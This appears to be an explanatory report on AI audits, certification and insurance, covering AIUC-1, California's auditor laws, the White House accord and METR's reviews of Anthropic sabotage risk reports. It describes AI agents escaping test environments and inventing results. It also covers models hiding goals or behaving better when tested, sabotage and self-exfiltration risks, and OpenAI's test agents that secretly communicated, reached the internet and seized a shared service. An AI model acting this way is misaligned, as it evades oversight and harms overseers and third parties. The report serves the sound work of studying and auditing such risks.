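| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of software tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of system change |
| Society | 2 | Implement or document guardrails against catastrophic misuse |

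Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. Some whole requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene in real time. The first seven data and privacy requirements are all mandatory, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter.

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show that the agent can use only approved tools and has a transaction limit, and that the system records every tool call. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so the refund vendor could drop its $200 approval step and still earn a certificate if its other controls were good enough. An underwriter relying on that step would have to make it a condition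 of the policy.

AIUC-1's Society domain requires much less. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the only "should" is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is reasonable for a shop's customer-service agent, since the vendor could hardly test for such misuse itself. But it means AIUC-1 relies on the frontier developer's own account, so a certificate for the agent can't replace an audit of the developer.

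Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The first step is deciding which agents to assess. AIUC then compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fix any gaps. Next it runs adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. An outside auditor such as Schellman then examines the evidence for the controls. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

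The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must pass further technical tests every quarter to keep it. Six requirements call for quarterly outside testing, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other high-risk outputs, hallucinations and tool calls. Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published what happens after a failed retest or how long the vendor has to fix the problem. An insurer would want to know, because its policy could run for months after the failure.

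Quarterly tests show how the agent behaves under attack at the time, but not whether staff reviewed alerts or followed the change-approval procedure between tests. The auditor checks such controls only once a year.

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), a company that makes AI voices, announced the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. It reports that its voice agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories but does not disclose how many they failed. The number of tests also does not establish how often agents will cause losses in use.

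The policy covers financial loss from data leakage and hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. Traditional insurers back the policy, but ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name them or give the policy's limit, price or exclusions. A customer can't tell from the announcement whether the policy would pay $50,000 or $50 million for a serious error, or whether any of the money would reach the customer.

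The certificate also does not automatically extend to the more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform. Customers apply for their own certificates, and ElevenLabs estimates that its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer got an agent that answers property inquiries certified in four weeks. The remaining work matters because each customer chooses what its agent can see and do. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

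### Who accredited the auditors

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the "First Accredited Auditor for AIUC-1". The text below that headline uses "authorized", which is more accurate. AIUC appoints the auditors of its own standard, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman is also accredited by the American accreditor ANAB, but that accreditation covers certifying management systems against ISO 42001, not AIUC-1.

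Other firms hold the same two kinds of recognition. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional AIUC-1 accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which assessors observe an auditor at work. ANAB accredited it separately for ISO 42001. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow AIUC-1 auditors. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI's sales page for AIUC-1 audits, advertises BSI's three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations. These accreditations are genuine, but a hurried buyer could easily assume they apply to the AIUC-1 work.

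The witness audit suggests that AIUC checks competence before it grants full status, and these are established firms. But no independent body oversees AIUC, which issues the AIUC-1 certificates itself. ANAB, by contrast, does not issue ISO 42001 certificates or arrange insurance for the companies that hold them, and its foreign counterparts review its work.

AIUC also departs from accredited practice by helping vendors fix gaps. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system certifiers, bars them from offering management-system consultancy because they could end up judging their own advice. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, but AIUC advises the vendor, tests the agent and makes the final decision.

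### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC writes the standard, appoints the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. Moody's was one of those agencies, and AIUC used its ratings as a model, according to TBPN Digest.

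AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they lose money when they are too lenient, because they also insure the agents they certify. This is a good answer in principle, since a fire insurer that covers a factory has a strong reason to inspect it carefully first. But it holds for AIUC only if AIUC bears a substantial part of the losses.

AIUC appears to bear little of the cost of claims. According to Mindgard, which cites unspecified media reports, AIUC is not a licensed insurer, and a partner company issues the policies and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC designs and prices the cover and keeps a commission on the premiums, and it may earn a further commission when claims are low. Mindgard sells testing for AI agents, so it is not a neutral source, but the arrangement it describes is common among start-ups that lack the capital to become insurers.

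To estimate how much this could matter, take 100 of the refund policies from earlier, each with a premium of about $154,000 and an expected loss of $100,000. Suppose AIUC's commission is 15% of premiums, the insurer's other costs are 10%, and AIUC also receives 20% of any profit. These rates are assumptions because AIUC has not published its own.

| | Two losses, as expected | Three losses |
|---|---|---|
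| Premiums | $15.4 million | $15.4 million |
| Claims | $10 million | $15 million |
| AIUC's basic commission | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| AIUC's share of profit | $0.3 million | $0 |

The third loss costs the insurer about $5 million in claims and AIUC about $300,000 in commission, or 6% of the loss. A fourth would cost AIUC nothing more that year. AIUC would keep whatever it had earned from certification, so approving a doubtful agent could still be profitable in the short term.

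The pressure on AIUC would be greater over several years. An insurer that kept losing money on certified agents would stop backing the policies, and the certificates would lose much of their appeal. This gives AIUC a reason to protect its reputation, but the pressure works slowly, and serious losses may be so rare that a lenient certifier goes undetected for years. AIUC could make its reply much stronger by taking a fixed share of every claim and publishing that share. At 20%, for example, each $5 million loss would cost it $1 million.

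The company that pays the claims has the best reason to be strict. AIUC's conflict of interest would matter less if Beazley's underwriters examined the test results themselves, questioned weak evidence and turned down some certified agents. Accepting every certificate would leave the judgment to AIUC, which has much less at stake.

Buyers face a different risk, because a retailer that relies on a vendor's certificate may have no claim under the vendor's policy. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so vendors have a lot of freedom in what they submit. AIUC proposed a definition in July 2026, but it was for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

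### Whether insurers can create the auditors they need

Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for independent assurance eventually. In the short term, though, it thinks insurers need a more developed assurance sector before they can do much to promote one. It therefore describes insurance as "not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake".

Insurers need evidence they can trust before they offer better terms, but vendors have little reason to pay for that evidence until it earns them better terms. Assurers also struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need to examine. An insurer can demand this access from a small vendor that wants a policy, but a frontier developer that can't buy enough cover anyway has less reason to agree. Partnership on AI thinks the insurance and assurance sectors will partly develop together on their own, and that policymakers and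 insurers could speed this up.

AIUC broke the deadlock by developing the standard, the testing and the insurance at the same time. Its first policy was in force within seven months of its public launch. Giving those roles to separate organizations would remove much of the conflict of interest, but insurers would then need independent testers whose results they could compare and were willing to use in pricing policies. Those testers would first have to agree on what to test and how.

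## The case for building standards before any mandate

People who want standards first also want to settle who may call themselves an auditor. They worry that auditors without agreed criteria will reach different conclusions about the same company, and that customers, insurers and legislators will trust all the reports equally.

Suppose half of all frontier developers have adequate safeguards. A rigorous auditor gives a clean report to 95% of the adequate developers and 10% of the inadequate ones. A clean report from this auditor raises the probability that a developer's safeguards are adequate from 50% to about 90%:

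0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90.

A second auditor works from vaguer criteria. It also passes 95% of adequate developers, but it passes 80% of inadequate ones, so its clean report raises the probability of adequate safeguards only to about 54%. Without common criteria, a reader can't easily tell the two reports apart, and a developer with weak safeguards has an incentive to hire the second auditor. An insurer who mistook the second report for the first would estimate a 10% chance of inadequate safeguards when the actual chance was about 46%.

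### The California Chamber of Commerce's objection

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups make this argument most clearly in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a companion bill, quotes the letter at length. The groups call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and say auditors lack standard procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. They want certified professionals who face legal consequences for negligence, keep clients' information confidential and apply standards clear enough for courts to rely on their reports.

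These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they benefit from delay. But some of their opponents see the same problem, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both California bills and wrote that there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI. The committee's staff concluded that the lack of a framework, more than a lack of interest, had kept audit requirements out of California law. For example, legislators removed a yearly audit from an earlier version of the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. But the staff based their conclusion partly on the trade groups' letter, and successful lobbying could explain the removal just as well.

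The Chamber also objected to the public body that would have written the standards, a seven-member commission proposed in the companion bill, SB 813, in June 2026. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The criticism of a small commission is fair, but a legislature that followed the Chamber's advice in full could wait most of a decade before it required an audit. TechNet, another trade group, added that California's definitions might conflict with those in Ohio and Connecticut, which were developing similar schemes.

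### SB 813: designating expert auditors

California's governor signed both bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest.

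Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency could therefore designate two IVOs that measure the same risk differently, and the Act has no rule for reconciling their results. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, starting at least 12 months after its designation. Those summaries could eventually show which methods most IVOs use, although an IVO may redact trade secrets.

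The company under assessment can pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the company from replacing a strict IVO the following year. The Illinois audit law has the same weakness.

Designation is voluntary, and the Act does not require anyone to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present a clean report, and the claimant could still argue that the auditor missed the problem.

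The bill originally offered developers much more. Under the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. An insurer could have roughly priced that presumption, because it would have made claims against certified developers harder to win. Legislators replaced the plan with the standards commission and then dropped the commission too.

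The final Act does not clearly require anyone to write the standards. The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. It must report their findings to the legislature, but the Act sets no deadline.

### AB 1405: registering auditors

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That would include a check on whether a frontier developer follows California's transparency law, but probably not a check on the refund vendor's $200 approval step, which no state law requires. Much of the market for certifying AI agents, including AIUC-1, may therefore fall outside the registry.

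To register, an auditor must pay a fee, list its credentials, and supply an operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information without first examining the applicant, and includes a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The Act requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between its members, but the agency would usually learn that a team lacked them only from a complaint.

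The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor must not have a financial or business interest that would impair its judgment, apart from a reasonable fee. It must not audit a control that it designed or operated for the client. It also must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the client that included responsibility for the matter under audit. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they could accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

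The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gap in the evidence or access it had. Insurers may find this reporting rule especially useful, because an underwriter could use the list to decide what to exclude from a policy.

Licensed accountants must register too, but the Act treats them as meeting its detailed reporting and independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which already regulates them. This gives the trade groups some of the professionals bound by standards that they asked for. As in Illinois, though, accountants would still need someone else to supply the criteria.

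### How the two Acts fit together

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Independent verification organisation | Registered AI auditor |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for anyone selling covered AI audits |
| Subject | The risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Check on entry | The agency applies published criteria | The auditor supplies information and pays a fee |
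| Method | The applicant proposes it | Recognised industry standards, where available |
| Deadline | Criteria by January 2028 | Registry by January 2029 |

A firm could be both an IVO and a registered auditor. As an IVO, it might estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, and as an auditor, it might check whether the developer had kept its published promises. MLex (2026) describes the legislation as a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That seems right, because neither Act requires any company to undergo an audit.

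California has therefore adopted half of the standards-first programme. It will identify auditors but has not agreed methods for them. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an audit can go ahead where no standard exists. Neither Act sets a pass mark, specifies limited or reasonable assurance, or gives auditors a right to see a developer's models or records. Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's registry has to open.

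### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, puts audits before standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and its text says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time" (KIOS, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

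The accord has four layers, in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.) They must also keep models from hacking other systems.
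2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third layer covers only whether a safeguard operates as intended. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch one kind of cyberattack and ignores nine others. If the monitor reliably catches that one kind, the auditor could truthfully say it is operating as intended. The auditor would need criteria from somewhere else to judge whether the monitor is good enough.

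The accord doesn't supply them. The National Law Review points out that it also lacks auditor qualifications, independence rules and reporting requirements, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter rules on who may carry out the assessments, but the text of the accord supports her argument.

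According to Reuters, the companies that agreed on 3 December to hire auditors also agreed to form the internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. That gap matters little, because auditors need time to plan. The much bigger concern is that the standards are internal, so each company is free to decide how demanding its own audit will be.

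The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to establish shared standards. These meetings could solve the problem, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that they may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies' lawyers may therefore prefer vague best practices to a firm agreement with competitors.

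In November, before the deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators and said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

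These evaluators could find serious faults without any common standard, which is a good reason not to make them wait for one. But their findings will not support an opinion on whether OpenAI's controls work as a whole. An insurer also couldn't use the findings to compare OpenAI with Google unless Google's evaluators happened to examine the same things in the same way.

### Britain and the European Union

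The UK government chose to improve the auditors first. Its September 2025 assurance roadmap, which covers the whole AI market and not just frontier developers, compared three ways to raise the quality of third-party checks: certifying or registering the people who do them, certifying their procedures, and accrediting their firms.

The roadmap focused first on assurers' ethics and skills. Methods for checking AI were still changing, so certifying a procedure might soon mean endorsing an outdated one, and the government expected little from accreditation while standards were so scarce. A code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills can be useful even while methods change, so the government planned to bring together a consortium to draft both, along with guidance on what information assurers need from their clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.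 The plan is sensible, but it would not give assessors a common test.

The European Union's AI Act shows that duties can be delayed when the law comes before the standards. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. These duties fall mainly on companies that supply or use high-risk systems. The law did not postpone the Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

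Missing standards were a main reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it also cited the slow appointment of national authorities and presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of digital regulation. The episode supports the claim that a duty without standards is hard to enforce. It is weaker evidence about audits, because companies may assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list.

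Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their suppliers may assess themselves only if they apply the official European standards, and otherwise they must go to an outside body. The AI Act therefore requires more outside checking where the standards are missing, and the outside body would have to work directly from the Act's general wording. People who want standards built first object to this kind of assessment.

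The Commission first proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the two later dates as a limit. The final law fixed the dates instead. The standards bodies now have a deadline that companies can plan around, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

### What happens in the meantime

People who want audits sooner object that voluntary schemes attract the companies that least need checking. A careful developer can pass an audit cheaply and advertise the result, while a careless one stays away because it would have to pay to fix problems first or risk a bad report. After California's legislators removed the presumption of reasonable care from SB 813, they had little left to offer careless developers as a reason to take part.

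This objection is weaker against the accord, because six large competitors signed it together, including OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. It is stronger for businesses that deploy AI, and Crowell & Moring notes that the accord also refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, a far larger group than the six signatories.

Companies can also lose interest in a voluntary promise. In November 2024, for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Reluctance to talk to a reporter just after an election doesn't prove that a company has abandoned its commitments, but customers had no way to hold it to them.

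Waiting also leaves today's systems unexamined. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court has yet to test these allegations, but if even a few are accurate, a registry that opens in 2029 will come too late for the models companies are running now.

Supporters of building standards first can answer that they want to delay only the legal duty, not the auditing. Companies and evaluators can try out methods voluntarily and publish what works, and standards bodies can base their standards on the results. Anthropic took roughly this view in 2024, arguing that the way to find suitable standards was to prototype a testing regime and learn from it.

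Anthropic has since changed its position. The California committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that failed these tests. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, while the government developed standards for evaluators and considered licensing them. Anthropic would also have to bear the costs of these requirements, but it could do so more easily than a smaller competitor.

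The case for writing standards before mandating audits is much stronger for some audits than for others. It is stronger for audits of catastrophic risk, because a mistaken finding that a model poses little such risk could encourage a developer to release it and an insurer to cover it. Checks on a developer's own records need not wait for standards. Where waiting is justified, someone must have the job of writing the standard and a deadline for finishing it. The European standards bodies have at least been given that job, while California has set deadlines for recognising auditors but none for agreeing what they should test.

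## What an auditor would have to check, and with what access

A standard for AI audits would have to start from the claims others want to rely on. The refund vendor's insurer wants to know whether a person still approves large refunds. A regulator wants to know whether a frontier developer's safeguards also cover its unreleased models. Eight claims cover most of what either would ask.

| Claim | Whom it concerns | Evidence that would settle it |
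|---|---|---|
| The audit describes the system now in use | Both | A record of the model version, instructions, filters and tools, which the auditor compares with the live system |
| The controls exist | Both | The auditor finds each control in the running system and tries to get past it |
| The controls worked all year | Both | A random sample of logs, alerts and staff responses from the whole period |
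| Model weights and customer data are secure | Weights: developers. Data: both | Attempted break-ins by testers, and logs of who opened or copied the files |
| The incident log is complete | Both | Incidents that the auditor found elsewhere and then looked up in the log |
| The audit covers internal uses | Mainly developers | A list of every model, which the auditor checks against computing records |
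| The company's own evaluations were sound | Mainly developers | A sample of tests that the auditor reruns, including tests the company did not publish |
| Someone could stop a release | Both | Interviews, decision records and a case in which that person did stop or delay one |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A written policy cannot settle any of these claims, because it shows only what the company intended.

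The incident log needs a different method from the rest. An auditor who picks entries from the log and confirms that they are accurate will never discover a missing one, so the search has to start outside it. Suppose the refund vendor's log lists 40 incidents. The auditor goes through customer complaints and finds 20 incidents, of which 16 are in the log. If the log catches 16 out of 20, or 80%, the true total is about

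40 ÷ 0.8 = 50,

and about ten incidents are missing. Even that is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to reach both the complaints desk and the log, while quiet ones reach neither.

For frontier developers, an auditor could start from incident lists that outsiders keep. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

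Authority to stop a release is also hard to verify from documents. An organisation chart may name a head of safety who can block a launch, but it does not show whether that person has ever done so or what happened afterwards. If nobody has blocked a launch, the auditor can ask staff separately who would decide in a specific emergency and compare their answers.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

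An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it at frontier developers.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-known product while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mostly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so even a faultless audit of ChatGPT would not have covered it.

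"Configuration drift" means that the auditor's results no longer match the settings in use. The same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions, filters and tools. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An auditor who tested only the ChatGPT version could therefore underestimate the research version's tendency to attack by a factor of 100.

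Features that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose the refund vendor's agent needs approval for any refund above $200, and a separate tool lets it divide an order into several shipments. Each feature passes its own test, but together they let the agent refund a $600 order in four payments of $150 without approval.

The fourth error concerns security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its unreleased models much more exposed. Brundage et al. report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. A thief who got a model's weights could run it without the filters the auditor had tested.

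To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Computing records are especially useful because training a large model takes many chips. If a developer can account for only 90% of its chips' working time, the auditor should ask what ran in the other 10%.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can rarely check all of this, so Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how thorough an audit was. The levels depend partly on technical access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see everything, including the weights.

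| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box, with the option to switch filters off; some internal documents | Gray-box; training and test logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | White-box for all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus inspections of chips and unannounced visits |
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
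| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and wider company practices | In principle, the whole company | The whole company, including its hardware |
| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |
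| Example of a conclusion | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | "We reproduced the company's evaluations, and it followed its release rules for this model" | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" |
| Feasibility (January 2026 estimate) | Immediately | By mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |
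| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The conclusions in the table are paraphrases of the paper's examples, and its authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The paper calls AAL-1 "limited assurance", but an underwriter should not assume it equals an accountant's limited assurance. The paper concedes that such short engagements would not count as audits under some other industries' standards.

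At AAL-1, an auditor cannot detect a gap between what a company promises in its documents and what its staff do, so a credible compliance report under the Illinois law needs something close to AAL-2. By the paper's estimate, such an audit costs at least $1 million, which is also the most that Illinois can fine a developer for a first violation. A developer that cared only about the fine could therefore save money by hiring a superficial auditor, but would save little or nothing by hiring a thorough one.

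Auditing the underlying model would cost a business that deploys AI far more than it could save in premiums. The refund vendor could save about $77,000 a year in premiums by halving its risk, but even an AAL-1 audit of the model it rents would cost four to eight times that. The vendor and its insurer therefore have to rely on an audit that the frontier developer pays for, and the vendor's own auditor can concentrate on the tools, permissions and approvals that the vendor added.

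Developers worry that auditors with deep access could leak secrets or lose them to thieves. Companies already manage a similar risk in takeovers, where a small "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files and report only its conclusions. AI auditors could work under similar restrictions, on the developer's premises or on laptops that the developer monitors. The tests also need protection from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

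The auditor also needs access to things the developer would not show a customer, such as a version of the model without safeguards, to find out how much harm it could do if they failed. Brundage and his co-authors propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a developer withholds records without a good reason. Otherwise a developer could improve its report by hiding the worst evidence.

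### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and his co-authors, three of whom work at METR, count a review that METR published in October 2025 among the first AAL-1 audits. The example is therefore not quite impartial, but METR published enough detail for readers to judge it themselves.

The review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model tampering with the training of its successors.

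For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the conclusion depended. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

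METR then graded each claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed with it. It agreed that the overall risk was low. But it only "mostly" agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4, could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because a model might act on bad goals without writing them down. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

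METR also compared the public version with the original and found the redactions justified and clearly marked. Illinois could usefully require the same check. Its law lets developers justify their own redactions and does not require anyone who has read the full text to confirm that the missing parts would not change a reader's conclusions.

But METR had to take a lot on trust, because all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, as documents or answers to questions. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. The review covers only sabotage, so an insurer worried about people using Claude to make a biological weapon would learn almost nothing from it.

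A more capable model proved harder to review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, though, it was "uncertain" whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment had methodological flaws, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

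METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Senator Cantwell's proposed audits would take place before release, so auditors would not have that evidence.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit describes a system on particular dates, but insurers and customers use the report for months afterwards. Brundage and his co-authors want each conclusion to name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lose its standing automatically when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be. On their principle, these would be reasonable triggers:

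| Change | Conclusions that should lapse |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the old one | All test results on what the model can do and tends to do |
| A new tool, permission or source of data | Results on what the agent can reach and how much damage it can do |
| A looser filter, new standing instructions or different routing between models | Results on misuse and harmful answers |
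| A new use, such as letting an internal model work unattended | Everything the auditor did not test in that use |
| A serious incident | The conclusion on every control that should have prevented it |
| A new head of safety or a rewritten release procedure | The conclusion on who can stop a release |

Sometimes a conclusion should lapse even though the audited company has changed nothing. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists the assumptions that must remain true for its conclusion to hold for later models. METR would add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

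A yearly certificate suits conclusions about a vendor's management much better than conclusions about its agent's behaviour. Suppose the vendor makes an average of six changes a year that matter to the agent's behaviour, at random times. The chance that none has happened *t* years after the audit is e^(−6*t*), which is 61% after one month, 22% after three months and about 0.2% after a year. Even with quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, each test would be out of date before the next one nearly four times in five. If the vendor reorganises its management only once every two years on average, the chance that a conclusion about management still holds after a year is 61%.

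An audit after every small change would be too expensive. The vendor could instead rerun a fixed set of tests automatically and call in the auditor when the results change by more than an agreed amount. In the earlier laboratory example, the agent resisted 96% of 500 attempts to trick it. A drop to 95% on the next run would probably be due to chance, but a drop to 90% almost certainly would not.

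An auditor can also limit its opinion to a named version of the evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of one section of another Anthropic risk report, one of the original text and one of a planned revision. It promised a further review if changes to the public version affected its opinion.

### What an audit of OpenAI would have needed to test

OpenAI's July 2026 incident began during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments and turned off some safeguards to measure how dangerous its models could be. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another.

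They did both through an internal service that the environments shared. Agents had begun leaving each other notes there in May, and by late May an internal team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

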